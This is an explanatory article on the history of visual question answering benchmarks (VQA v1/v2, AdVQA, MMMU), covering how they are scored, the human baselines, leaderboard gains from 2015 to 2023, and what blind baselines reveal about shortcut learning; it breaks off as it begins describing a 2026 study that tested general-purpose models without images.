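# Short-run benchmark gains in visual question answering as evidence about AI capability trends

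## What a visual question answering benchmark measures

Visual question answering (VQA) is a task in artificial intelligence research in which a system answers an ordinary-language question about an image. For a photograph showing two cats and a television, one question is "How many cats are in the image?" and the right answer is "2". Another is "What brand is the tv?" and the right answer is "LG". Both questions come from real test sets. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) prints them side by side because three systems of that time all got the cats right and the television wrong.

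Researchers track progress in visual question answering (VQA) with benchmarks. Each benchmark has a fixed collection of images, questions and human answers, plus a rule that turns a system's answers into a single score. The most common VQA benchmark appeared in 2015, and a revised version replaced it in 2017. Scores on it climbed for several years, then began to level off near the human score. Anyone judging how fast AI is advancing has to rely largely on histories like this one, so it matters how the scores are produced.

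### How the questions and answers came about

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first version of the benchmark, VQA v1, built on 204,721 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a public collection of scenes that contain several objects each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote three questions per photograph, 614,163 in total. In pilot runs, the researchers asked people for questions that a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot" would have trouble answering, and the robot version produced the most varied questions. The final instructions therefore described a robot that could already name the objects, the place and people's expressions, and told workers to stump it with a question that any person looking at the picture could easily answer.

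Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase. Most answers are very short, and 89% of them are a single word. About 38% of the questions have "yes" or "no" for an answer and about 12% have a number. The rest, roughly half, go under the label "other" and cover colours, sports, animals, places and so on. (Version 1 also had a set of clip-art scenes and a multiple-choice track. Neither matters here.)

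Systems could guess many version 1 answers from the wording of the question alone, so version 2 keeps the photographs but aims to give every question a second one, similar to the original but with a different answer. To find these, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, ran each photograph through an image-recognition network, which turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and found the 24 photographs with the closest lists. A worker saw these 24 along with the question and the old answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the old answer was wrong. For "What is the woman doing?", that meant a picture of a woman doing something else. Ten new workers then answered the question for the new picture.

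The pairing is incomplete. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable picture among the 24, often because the object was small or the needed contrast was rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Even so, v2 is nearly twice the size of v1. According to the home page of VQA, the project that maintains both versions, v2 has 1,105,904 questions on the same 204,721 photographs, and the full releases of v1 and v2 came out in October 2015 and April 2017.

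### From answers to a score

People word things differently, and sometimes they disagree outright. Agrawal and colleagues give the case of a question to which "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be correct answers. So the scoring rule gives credit by agreement. If *n* annotators (the workers who supplied the answers) wrote exactly what the system answered, the answer earns

accuracy = min(*n* / 3, 1).

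The rule applies separately to each group of nine annotators formed by leaving out one of the ten. The answer's final mark is the average of its marks from those ten groups.

Suppose a system answers "tan" and two of the ten annotators wrote "tan". In eight of the ten groups, both are present and the answer earns 2/3. In the other two, one of them is left out and the answer earns 1/3. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.3 for one matching annotator, 0.9 for three and 1 for four or more. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018), which used the official evaluation tool, lists the same scores. Full marks therefore require four matching annotators, although someone reading only the formula might expect three to be enough.

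The official evaluation page, VQA's *Results Format Overview*, prescribes the same averaging to keep machine scores consistent with the human figures. Each of the ten annotators can be compared only with the other nine, so a machine's answer is also compared with nine people at a time. According to the page, the software first puts the answer in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", and removes most punctuation, then counts only exact matches.

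If six annotators answer "yes" to a question and four answer "no", both answers earn full marks. If most annotators write "happy" and the system answers "joyful", it may earn nothing. A system's benchmark score is its average mark over all questions, as a percentage. A one-point rise can mean that one question in a hundred went from no credit to full credit, or that the system switched to more popular wordings on a larger number of questions.

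### Leaderboards and the human baseline

The organisers publish the annotators' answers to the training questions, which systems learn from, and to the validation questions, which researchers use to check their work. They withhold the answers to the test questions, so a team uploads its system's answers to a server, which returns a score.

Hiding the test answers does not fully prevent overfitting, which means fitting a system to a particular test at the expense of the task. A team that submits often enough can still tune its system to the hidden answers by watching how its score changes. The organisers therefore divide the test set into four parts. Under the 2021 contest rules (VQA, 2021), researchers used "test-dev" for debugging and could submit up to ten times a day. Papers were to report results on "test-standard", which were also used for the public leaderboard and were limited to one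 submission a day and five in total. Results on "test-challenge" decided the winners of the yearly contest. The organisers keep results on "test-reserve" private, compare them with those on test-standard, and investigate if the gap is large.

The best score is the highest published score on a benchmark up to a given date. Plotted over time, it never falls, and most charts of AI progress show a line of this kind. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, an edition of a yearly survey of AI statistics, took its VQA accuracy data from the project itself. The line tracks only the leading system, not the typical one, and can join scores that are not fully comparable. According to the programme of VQA's *Visual Question Answering Workshop at CVPR 2021* (2021), the 2016 contest used v1 and the next five used v2, so a line from 2016 to 2017 combines results from two versions of the benchmark. *Simple Baseline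 for Visual Question Answering* (2015) also criticises some teams for not following the standard set-up in the first months. A much smaller inconsistency comes from a bug fix in the 2021 scoring software, which could change a result by about 0.1 points.

Charts usually include a horizontal line for the human baseline, the score people get under the benchmark's own scoring rule. Because that rule rewards agreement, the baseline measures how often annotators write the same answer. On v1, Agrawal and colleagues report a baseline of 83.30%, with 95.77% on yes/no questions and only 72.67% on "other" questions, where there are more ways to word an answer. Much of the 17-point gap below 100% may not reflect any failure to see what is in the picture. The baseline is also not an upper limit, since a system that always gave the most popular wording would beat the average annotator.

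The human baseline also depends on which questions are sampled. Agrawal and colleagues measured 80.62% on a random sample of 3,000 v1 questions. For v2, Sheng and colleagues report 80.78% on test-dev and 84.73% on their set of validation questions. This difference of about four points between two samples of the same dataset matters when a system comes within a point or two of "human performance".

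### Score and capability

A score is the number a system gets on one benchmark under one scoring rule. It is evidence about a capability, which is what the system can do across the range of situations the benchmark is meant to represent. For VQA, the capability is something like answering any reasonable question a person might ask about any picture they have. Nobody can test that directly, and the score can fail to reflect it in several ways.

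An overall VQA score can hide a large weakness on a rare type of question, because each type counts only in proportion to its frequency. In v1, questions that begin with "what time" make up 0.67% of the total, so a system that failed every one of them would lose at most two thirds of a point. Yet telling the time from a picture is an ordinary task, and it has stayed hard. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, puts the best system on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, at 50.6%, against about 90% for people.

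The same averaging hides uneven progress. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) observed that the overall score had risen because scores on "other" questions had improved markedly, even though scores on "number" questions had stalled. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (Kafle and Kanan, 2017) argued that flaws in the datasets and the scoring inflated the results, which depended mostly on the easier questions.

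Scores also depend on how the questions are chosen. Sheng and colleagues had workers ask the winner of the 2020 VQA contest questions intended to make it fail. The researchers then gave the questions it got wrong to other systems. One of them, VisualBERT, scored 70.37% on v2 and 28.70% on the new set, whereas people scored 80.78% and 91.18%. The 28.70% does not measure VisualBERT's overall capability, because the new set contains only questions that a strong system had already got wrong. The workers' success rate is a fairer measure. Of their 75,669 attempts, 37.69% produced a valid question that the contest winner got wrong. The winner scored about 73.5% on v2, so it did worse when people were trying to make it fail, but by much less than the selected questions suggest.

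Published claims often treat a benchmark score as if it were the capability. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that performs similarly to or slightly better than people "on VQA". Sheng and colleagues wrote in the same year that the problem was far from solved. Both claims can be true if "human parity" refers to a score under the rule above and "the problem" refers to the capability.

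An older example comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who estimated that their best system performed as well as a 4.74-year-old child. They asked workers how old a person would need to be to answer each question, multiplied each age by the system's accuracy on that question, and averaged the results. The "age" looks like little more than the score in different units. The workers' ages averaged 8.98, of which 4.74 is 53%, and the system's accuracy ranged only from about 61% on the questions judged easiest to about 48% on those judged hardest. Even a system that answered every question correctly would get an age of only about nine. Agrawal and colleagues did warn that the ages were only the workers' impressions, but the calculation also doesn't compare the system's answers with those of actual children.

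The score still has some value, because systems that cannot handle images at all do badly on the benchmark. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016), which proposed the task as a yardstick for AI in general, already acknowledged that someone might find solutions that did not require "true AI", and described plans to add new questions and images as old ones became too easy.

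### What a rise could mean

Suppose the best score on such a benchmark rises by several points within two or three years. There are at least three ways to interpret that gain as evidence about where AI is going.

The rise in VQA scores could be a sign of broad progress. The systems may have improved because of better methods that are also useful for many tasks besides answering questions about pictures. If so, performance should also have improved over the same years on tasks that have little to do with VQA, including tasks without images.

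A benchmark gain could also reflect progress on this task only. Systems would then be better at answering questions about images, including new photographs and questions from people who had never heard of the benchmark. But the gain would come from work specific to the task, such as better ways to connect the words of a question to regions of a picture, so it would be little evidence of progress in areas like writing software or proving theorems.

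On the narrowest reading, the systems improved only on this dataset. They adapted to COCO photographs, to the habits of Mechanical Turk workers trying to stump an imaginary robot, and to the short answers that four people out of ten are likely to agree on. Most of the gain would then disappear on new questions written by other people about other pictures. The three readings can also each be partly true. In a five-point rise, some points might carry over to other tasks, some only to other pictures, and some to nothing beyond the benchmark.

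## How scores rose from 2015 to 2026

Which of these readings fits the VQA record depends largely on what researchers changed each time the score rose. A better general training method can help with many other tasks, but a module that reads clocks has little other use.

No single source covers the whole period. Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* covers the first two years. It is a notebook of published results compiled in 2017 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group. For later years, Papers With Code 2's community page *Visual Question Answering (VQA) on VQA v2 test-std* republishes an archived leaderboard with 40 results from papers dated December 2016 to May 2023. Yan and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba printed the top leaderboard entries of 2021 next to their own. The highest score comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index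 Report 2023*.

Most dates in the table are the papers' dates, and a team may have submitted its score earlier or later. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that answer together, for example by voting. "Unmarked" means that the source does not indicate whether an ensemble produced the score.

| Date | Benchmark | System | Score (%) | Single or ensemble | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
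| May 2015 | v1 | LSTM Q+I | 58.2 | Unmarked | Eckersley and Nasser |
| Jan 2016 | v1 | SAN | 58.9 | Unmarked | Eckersley and Nasser |
| Mar 2016 | v1 | CNN-RNN | 59.5 | Unmarked | Eckersley and Nasser |
| May 2016 | v1 | HQI+ResNet | 62.1 | Unmarked | Eckersley and Nasser |
| June 2016 | v1 | MCB | 66.5 | Apparently seven models | Eckersley and Nasser |
| Dec 2016 | v2 | MCB | 62.27 | Unmarked | Eckersley and Nasser |
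| July 2017 | v2 | Up-Down | 70.34 | Probably ensemble | Eckersley and Nasser |
| May 2018 | v2 | BAN | 70.4 | Unmarked | Papers With Code 2 |
| June 2019 | v2 | MCAN | 70.9 | Unmarked | Papers With Code 2 |
| July 2019 | v2 | BGN | 75.92 | Ensemble | Papers With Code 2 |
| 2020 | v2 | GridFeat+MoVie | 76.29 | Unmarked | Yan and colleagues |
| Jan 2021 | v2 | VinVL | 77.45 | Ten models | Papers With Code 2 |
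| June 2021 | v2 | AliceMind (contest winner) | 79.34 | Probably ensemble | Yan and colleagues |
| Aug 2021 | v2 | AliceMind-MMU | 81.26 | 46 models and two extra modules | Yan and colleagues |
| Aug 2021 | v2 | SimVLM | 80.34 | Unmarked | Papers With Code 2 |
| Nov 2021 | v2 | VLMo | 81.3 | Unmarked | Papers With Code 2 |
| Feb 2022 | v2 | OFA | 81.98 | Unmarked | Papers With Code 2 |
| May 2022 | v2 | mPLUG-Huge | 83.62 | Unmarked | Papers With Code 2 |
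| Aug 2022 | v2 | BEiT-3 | 84.03 | Unmarked | Papers With Code 2 |
| 2022 | v2 (test-dev) | PaLI | 84.30 | Unmarked | AI Index |
| May 2023 | v2 | ONE-PEACE | 82.52 | Unmarked | Papers With Code 2 |

Neither the near standstill in the table between July 2017 and June 2019 nor the five-point jump within a month that followed is likely to be real. The community leaderboard is missing some results, including both of AliceMind's 2021 scores and a 75.23% entry for MCAN that Yan and colleagues list. The table also mixes single models with ensembles. Up-Down's 70.34% is probably an ensemble score, since a paper from two weeks later used the same kind of image features and got 70.3% with an ensemble. If the 70.4% and 70.9% came from single models, those models had caught up with an ensemble of older ones, and a chart of best scores would not show that progress.

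### Why v1 and v2 need separate lines

Eckersley and Nasser plotted v1 and v2 on one chart as two series in different colours. The clearest reason for keeping them separate is that systems tested on both scored about four points lower on v2. An improved version of the 2015 system scored 58.16% on v1 and 54.22% on v2. MCB scored 66.5% on v1 and 62.27% on v2, although the first figure apparently comes from seven models combined and the second may not.

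A joined line would therefore drop by more than four points in the second half of 2016, even though no system had got worse. It would show a net gain of 3.8 points from June 2016 to July 2017, whereas v2 alone shows a gain of 8.1 points in less than eight months. Adding four points to every v2 score would not correct the line, because Goyal and colleagues designed v2 to make guessing from the question harder, so systems that relied more on guessing should lose more points.

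The eight-point gain on v2 also overstates progress. The starting score came from a system that other researchers had designed for v1, so some of the gain probably came just from adapting to the new dataset. Two other entries from July 2017 scored 68.07% and 68.16%, so Up-Down's rivals had also gained about six of the eight points.

Another easy mistake is to mix scores from the open-ended and multiple-choice tracks of v1. MCB scored 70.1% on the multiple-choice track, and plotting that figure alongside v2 scores would make it seem that scores barely improved the next year.

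### Attention and object detectors

The system that scored 58.2% in 2015 used a recurrent network to process the question one word at a time, then combined the result with a summary of the whole picture. The first big change was attention, which uses the question to calculate how much weight to give each part of the picture. For "What colour is the bus?", the parts that show the bus should get much more weight than the sky.

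Attention raised the score only slightly at first. Three attention systems from the first months of 2016 scored between 58.24% and 59.5% on v1. Then three papers appeared within a week with scores of 62.1%, 61.84% and 66.5%. The 62.1% system applied attention to the words as well as the picture and used ResNet, a stronger image-recognition network. MCB added a new way of multiplying together the numbers that represent the question and the picture. Attention was only one of several changes behind the gain of about eight points in the first year.

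A contest deadline explains the timing of that jump. According to VQA (2016), the first contest closed on 5 June, and MCB's paper is dated 6 June. Up-Down's score also dates from the month of a contest. Teams save their best work and largest ensembles for deadlines, so a steep rise over a few weeks does not necessarily mean that the underlying research sped up.

Up-Down's main contribution was to use an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. Earlier systems had usually divided a picture into a fixed grid. Up-Down represented it as a set of objects, each with its own list of numbers, and used attention to select among the objects. Its lead of about two points over the other entries of that month is a better estimate of the benefit of this change than the full eight points.

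Improving the detector raised scores again in 2021. VinVL paired a much larger detector, trained on four public datasets, with OSCAR, an existing system for relating text to pictures. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, OSCAR's larger version scored 73.82% and VinVL's 76.60%, both as single models. Microsoft, which developed VinVL, reported record scores on seven vision-and-language benchmarks, including VQA. Better image features therefore helped beyond VQA, though all seven benchmarks combined pictures and text.

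Much of the gain from detectors may have come from the labels they were trained on rather than from the boxes. Yan and colleagues trained one model on detected objects and another on a plain grid, and the two scored 77.17% and 77.13%. The object model did better on number questions (63.69% against 59.99%), probably because separate objects are easier to count, but the grid model made up nearly all of the difference on other questions. An earlier study had found that grids work well when their network is trained on Visual Genome, a dataset in which people labelled objects and their properties.

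### Pretraining, size and ensembles

In 2019, several teams turned to pretraining, which means training a network on a large collection of data before adapting it to a specific task. The network was usually a Transformer, a design made mostly of attention layers. LXMERT, one of the first such systems, learned to fill in missing words in captions, identify hidden objects, tell whether a caption matched a picture, and answer questions about pictures. According to Yan and colleagues, it was pretrained on 9.18 million pairs of pictures and sentences, which included only 180,000 different pictures.

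Many of those pictures were COCO photographs, and the pretraining questions included VQA v2's own. A gain from this kind of pretraining is therefore partly a gain from more practice on the same kind of material, which fits the narrowest reading. (The community leaderboard has "No" for LXMERT in its column on extra training data, so that column can't settle which systems used any.)

Scores for single models rose from about 71% for the first pretrained systems in August 2019 to 75.27% for UNIMO at the end of 2020. Better image features contributed to this rise, as well as pretraining. In January 2020, a single model with improved grid features and no pretraining reached 74.16%, slightly above the 74.02% scored by the larger version of UNITER, a well-known pretrained model. Replacing only MCAN's image features with such features raised its score from 70.9% to 72.71%.

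A big advantage of pretraining was that teams could seek further gains by adding more data. Alibaba's researchers used the LXMERT collection and about 3 million additional captioned pictures. They also initialized the text part of their network from StructBERT, a language model trained only on text. Progress in language research thus contributed directly to VQA, as the broad reading would predict, although none of these comparisons isolates how much it added.

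Larger networks helped too, but modestly. Yan and colleagues list eight systems in two sizes, with 110 million and 345 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. (A ninth has no large score.) Here are the five from other teams or with the most telling differences, on test-dev:

| System | 110 million | 345 million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 73.16 | 73.61 | 0.45 |
| VinVL | 75.95 | 76.52 | 0.57 |
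| UNITER | 72.70 | 73.82 | 1.12 |
| UNIMO | 73.79 | 75.06 | 1.27 |
| Alibaba's combined-feature model | 76.80 | 77.59 | 0.79 |

Tripling a network's size raised scores by between half a point and a little over one point. A team can keep doing this for as long as it can pay for the computing, and the gain looks fairly dependable, but at this rate it would take several triplings to match the gain from one new detector.

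Ensembles are the least informative source of progress. Different models make partly different mistakes, so voting cancels some errors without improving any single model. Ten VinVL models together scored 77.45%, compared with 76.60% for one. UNIMO's leaderboard entry scored 3.1 points higher than its single model, presumably because the entry was also an ensemble. Once a team has combined several dozen models, adding more brings little improvement, and few people would run that many to answer one question.

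### The first score above the human baseline

Alibaba's team, AliceMind, won the last contest of the period with a score of 79.34%, according to VQA's *Visual Question Answering Workshop* (2021). Two months later, its ensemble with two special modules scored 81.26% on test-standard, 0.43 points above the human baseline of 80.83%. IT Brief New Zealand's *Alibaba's AI model outperforms humans in global challenge* (2021), published on 20 August, called this narrow lead the first time that a machine had outperformed humans in understanding images to answer questions.

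Yan and colleagues measured how much each part of their system contributed on test-dev. Their best single model scored 77.59%, more than three points below the human figure. A vote among 46 models raised the score to 80.05%, still below the human figure. Adding a module for reading text in pictures raised it to 81.00%, which passed the human figure, and adding another for reading clocks raised it to 81.27%.

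The researchers had picked these two modules by studying the questions on which their general system had very low confidence. An algorithm sorted these questions into five groups by similarity. One group, with 10.0% of the questions, was about clocks. Two others, with 26.4% and 15.1%, were about words on signs or clothes and numbers on vehicles. The general system could have answered few of the text questions, because it chose every answer from a fixed list of 3,129 common ones and could not give a bus number that wasn't on the list. The new module copied the answer from the text in the picture.

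That fix is useful outside the benchmark, since many pictures contain text. The clock module is more specialized. The team collected about 10,400 pictures to train it and gained 0.27 points. Yan and colleagues planned to automate the search for weak spots, and more modules could follow, but each new one would have fewer wrong answers left to correct.

The overall lead also conceals large differences between types of question:

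| | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 95.48 | 81.29 | 67.97 | 80.83 |
| AliceMind-MMU | 93.55 | 72.01 | 72.67 | 81.26 |
| SimVLM | 93.29 | 66.54 | 72.23 | 80.34 |
| PASH-SFE | 92.45 | 76.57 | 68.82 | 79.47 |

Alibaba's system scored below people on yes/no questions and far below them on number questions, but passed them overall because it did better on "other" questions, which make up about half of the dataset. If the test questions have the same mix of types as the validation questions, the lead on "other" questions added about 2.3 points to its overall score relative to people's, while the yes/no and number questions took away about 1.9. Part of the lead may come from having learned the popular wordings, which VQA's scoring rule rewards. Yan and colleagues instead attribute it to their system's knowledge of things like dog breeds and furniture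 styles that ordinary annotators could not name. Both explanations are plausible, and the scores are not enough to distinguish between them.

Systems with similar overall scores can also have different abilities. PASH-SFE, another 2021 entry, scored only 0.13 points higher than that year's contest winner overall, but 11 points higher on number questions.

Yan and colleagues also report that their system read clocks better than people did, scoring 86.00% against 60.66%. This comparison is weak evidence because it rests on only seven questions in a sample of 1,000.

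### Did AI pass people in 2020 or 2021?

AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) states that AI passed the human baseline in "visual reasoning" in 2020. The chart legend identifies the benchmark as VQA. On Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a separate test in which a system must also choose the right reason for its answer, the best score in 2023 was 81.6, still below the human score of 85.

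The VQA v2 results do not support the 2020 date. The highest entry from a 2020 paper in the table scored 76.29%, about 94% of the human baseline, and VinVL's ten models were still more than three points below the baseline in January 2021. The first claim to have passed it came in August 2021 from Alibaba researchers, who compared their system with the best previous entries and presented it as the first to do so.

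The 2024 edition offers no explanation. Its chart shows each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, so the line for VQA would cross 100% between the marks for 2020 and 2021. Perhaps someone read the earlier mark as the year of the crossing. Either way, 2021 is the date to use when calculating how long a benchmark lasts. A system passed the baseline a little over four years after v2's full release in April 2017.

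The reports also use slightly different baselines. The 2023 AI Index compares test-dev scores with 80.78%, while Alibaba compared a test-standard score with 80.83%. The difference slightly affects a lead of half a point but doesn't change the 2020 date.

### Large pretrained models, and the end of the record

SimVLM reached 80.34% in the same month as Alibaba's announcement, and within a year several large pretrained models had well exceeded the human baseline. VQA was now one of many tasks these models performed. The 2023 AI Index describes Microsoft's BEiT-3 and Google's PaLI as single systems that did well across a variety of vision and language benchmarks.

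BEiT-3 is the best evidence in the record for a gain that extended beyond VQA. When it came out, it had the top score on nine tasks. It raised the previous best on VQA v2 from 82.3% to 84.0%, and on a test of whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of pictures from 87.0% to 92.6%. It also improved, but only slightly, on tests without language, such as naming the main object in a photograph (89.0% to 89.6%) and outlining every object in a scene (61.4 to 62.8). These results count against the idea that researchers had merely adapted to one dataset. But all nine tasks involved pictures, so the results are not evidence about writing software or proving theorems.

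The size of the VQA gain is also open to question. BEiT-3's developers took 82.3% as the previous record in the comparison above. The community leaderboard lists a score of 83.62% for mPLUG-Huge, from a paper three months earlier. Against that score, BEiT-3's gain was 0.4 points rather than 1.7.

The best score rose faster as it neared the human baseline, then stopped rising after 2022. It gained 7.1 points in the three and a half years from Up-Down to VinVL's ensemble, and another 6.6 points in the 20 months from VinVL to BEiT-3. ONE-PEACE, the newest entry on the community leaderboard, scored 82.52% in May 2023, below the record. The 2024 AI Index noted no improvement on VQA since 2022 and dropped it, along with several other benchmarks whose scores had stalled. It said such standstills might mean that AI abilities had reached a plateau or that researchers had moved on to harder problems.

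### From everyday photographs to college exams

MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) was one of the harder tests that replaced VQA in the AI Index. Researchers in the United States and Canada released it in 2023. It has about 11,500 college-level questions from six broad fields, ranging from art and the humanities to medicine and engineering. The questions come with charts, maps, tables and chemical structures rather than everyday photographs.

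In January 2024, Google's Gemini Ultra had the best overall score, 59.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4V at 56.8%. The AI Index reports 82.6% for "medium-level human experts". Gemini Ultra was about 23 points below that, a slightly smaller gap than the 25 points between the first v1 system in the table and the v1 human baseline.

The distance from people varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Best system (%) | Human experts (%) |
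|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social science | 78.3 | 85.0 |
| Health and medicine | 67.3 | 78.8 |
| Business | 59.3 | 86.0 |
| Science | 54.7 | 84.7 |
| Technology and engineering | 47.1 | 79.1 |

The AI Index also gives a best score of 51.4% for art and design, by Qwen-VL-MAX. That is exactly the system's overall score, so it may be a copying error. The text says Gemini Ultra leads in every subject, but the edition's own table shows GPT-4V leading in business and science.

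These early scores call for some caution because Gemini Ultra's result came from its developers and the scores are for MMMU's validation questions. The organisers keep answers secret only for the larger test set. VQA papers, by contrast, had to report results on questions with secret answers.

MMMU scores cannot continue the VQA trend line, for much the same reason that v2 scores could not continue v1's. People lose points on VQA largely because of wording, but on MMMU they lose points because they don't know enough chemistry or accounting. A system could improve on MMMU by learning more facts from text, without getting better at interpreting images. The 59.4% score also dates from the benchmark's first months, and developers have released several generations of stronger systems since.

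## How much of a score comes from seeing the image

Researchers can test how well a system does without seeing the images by giving it only the questions. Its score is called a blind baseline, and on VQA this baseline has been high from the start. Part of any VQA score can therefore come from shortcuts, which are regularities in a dataset that let a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure.

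### How to answer without looking

People who write questions while looking at a photograph tend to ask about what is in it, so they ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" mostly when there is one. Goyal and colleagues report that in v1, the answer is "yes" for 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock". A system that always answers "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" scores 87% on them without reading the rest of the question. The answer "2" is correct for 39% of the questions that begin "How many", and "tennis" is correct for 41% of those that begin "What sport is".

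Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer is marked either right or wrong. On 1,000 of these sport questions, a system that always answers "tennis" gets 410 right. Suppose a second system recognises the sport in half of the pictures, whatever the sport, and answers "tennis" for the rest. It gets 500 right by recognising the sport and another 205 (41% of the other 500) by default, so it scores 70.5% while recognising the sport in only half of the pictures.

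Subtracting the blind score of 41% leaves 29.5 points, which is too low an estimate of what the system sees. Many of the pictures it recognised do show tennis, and the blind system gets those right too. To recover the true half, divide the difference by the 59 points that the blind system left unanswered:

share seen = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

where *a* is the score with the image and *b* the blind score. The formula assumes that the system recognises tennis no better than other sports. Real systems are usually better at common cases, so it gives only a rough estimate.

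### The blind baselines of 2015

Agrawal and colleagues published blind scores alongside their first results on v1:

| Who answers | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most common answer for the type of question | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Neural network, question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Same network with the image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
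| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People with the image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

The picture added only 7.4 points to the network's score, and most of that came from questions in the "other" category. It added about two points each on yes/no and number questions. In one comparison, the score on questions beginning "How many" was lower with the picture (40.33%) than without it (43.78%).

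The network also guessed better than people did, by almost ten points. People have more common sense, but the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of the dataset's answers. The gap roughly measures how much the network gained from learning which answers are popular in this dataset and how its annotators word them, rather than from knowledge of the world.

### Making guesses less useful

Version 2 pairs most questions with two similar pictures that have different answers, so a system that can't see the pictures should get at least one of each pair wrong. Goyal and colleagues measured the effect by training several systems on version 1 and testing them on both versions. They then trained the same systems on version 2.

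| System | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 |
| The 2015 network with the image | 54.40 | 47.56 | 51.62 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.09 | 50.31 | 54.57 |
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.14 |

Goyal and colleagues took the fall from the first column to the second as evidence that the systems had relied heavily on the wording of questions. The table supports that conclusion but also limits it. The three systems with images lost between 6.1 and 6.8 points, and the question-only system lost 6.8. Balancing the dataset therefore removed points that had come from guessing but hardly changed the advantage from having the picture, which for MCB was 12.2 points on v1 and 12.8 on v2.

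VQA-CP goes further by making common answers misleading. "CP" stands for "changing priors", where a prior is what one would expect before seeing the picture. Three of the original VQA paper's authors and a colleague introduced it in 2018. Sheng and colleagues write that answers that are popular for a type of question in the training data are rarer in the test data, and vice versa.

Suppose "tennis" were the answer to 41% of the sport questions in training but only 10% in the test. A system that always answers "tennis" would fall from 41% to 10%. A system that recognises the sport half the time and otherwise answers "tennis" would fall from 70.5% to 55%, even though it sees just as well. VQA-CP shifts answer frequencies in this way, so a large drop on it is evidence that a system relies on common answers, but it doesn't mean that the system can't use pictures. A developer who knows that the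 frequencies reverse can also raise a system's score without improving its vision, by training it to avoid popular answers.

### Questions written to fool one system

Sheng and colleagues built the 2021 dataset AdVQA (Adversarial VQA) by having workers write questions about photographs that MoViE+MCAN, the 2020 contest winner, would answer wrongly. Workers could stop after ten failed tries on a photograph. Two other workers checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the picture was necessary and sufficient for answering the question, and a third broke ties. Ten more people then supplied the reference answers.

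By the time the researchers presented the dataset at the NeurIPS conference, the number of attempts had grown to 208,932, and 36.17% of these produced a confirmed failure. From those questions they drew a sample of 46,807. The results on the final test set are starker than anything on v2:

| Who answers | VQA v2 (%) | AdVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 89.01 |
| BERT, question only | 43.59 | 30.24 |
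| MoViE+MCAN, the model that workers fooled | 73.58 | 13.89 |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained with another seed | 69.81 | 30.02 |
| UNITER, large version | 73.58 | 29.66 |
| VisualBERT | 70.40 | 31.96 |
| UniT | 64.34 | 32.12 |
| M4C, which can read text in pictures | 67.66 | 36.57 |

People did better on AdVQA than on VQA v2, so the questions are not obscure. But most systems given the image scored about 30%, roughly the same as BERT, a language model given only the question. Always giving the most common answer for each question type scored 31.86%.

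The two rows for MoViE+MCAN need careful interpretation. Both models have the same design, but they started training from different random numbers, set by a "seed". The copy scored 16 points higher than the original, which the workers had tried to fool. Much of the original model's drop thus comes from selecting questions that it had failed. (It still got 13.89% because annotators sometimes disagreed and the scoring rule gives partial credit. On questions where all ten agreed, it scored 0.18%.) Sheng and colleagues mention another possible cause of the gap. They used AdVQA's validation questions to pick the best version of every other system, which they could not do for the fooled model. The copy also scored nearly four points lower on v2, so the seed may not have been the only difference.

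Selection probably affects the other systems too, since systems trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. This could explain why BERT, without the image, scored 67.25% on yes/no questions, while the MoViE+MCAN copy, with the image, scored only 50.42%. The most common answer is "no" in AdVQA but "yes" in v2. If the fooled model answered "yes" too often, the yes/no questions that fooled it would mostly have the answer "no", and they would also fool any system with the same bias. The image helped a little on "other" questions, where BERT scored 14.39%, the copy 19.26% and VisualBERT 21.23%.

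The systems also have real weaknesses that v2 tests less often. Number questions make up 36% of AdVQA but 12% of v2, and the best system in the table is the one that can read text. Further training on AdVQA's 10,000 validation questions raised VisualBERT from 31.96% to 39.49%, so some of the gap comes from unfamiliarity with the questions, but VisualBERT still scored about 50 points below people.

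### General-purpose models without the picture

The blind test returned to prominence in 2026, this time applied to general-purpose models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro on six benchmarks. Three cover general subjects: MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the college-level MMMU, and two video tests, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The others are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions).

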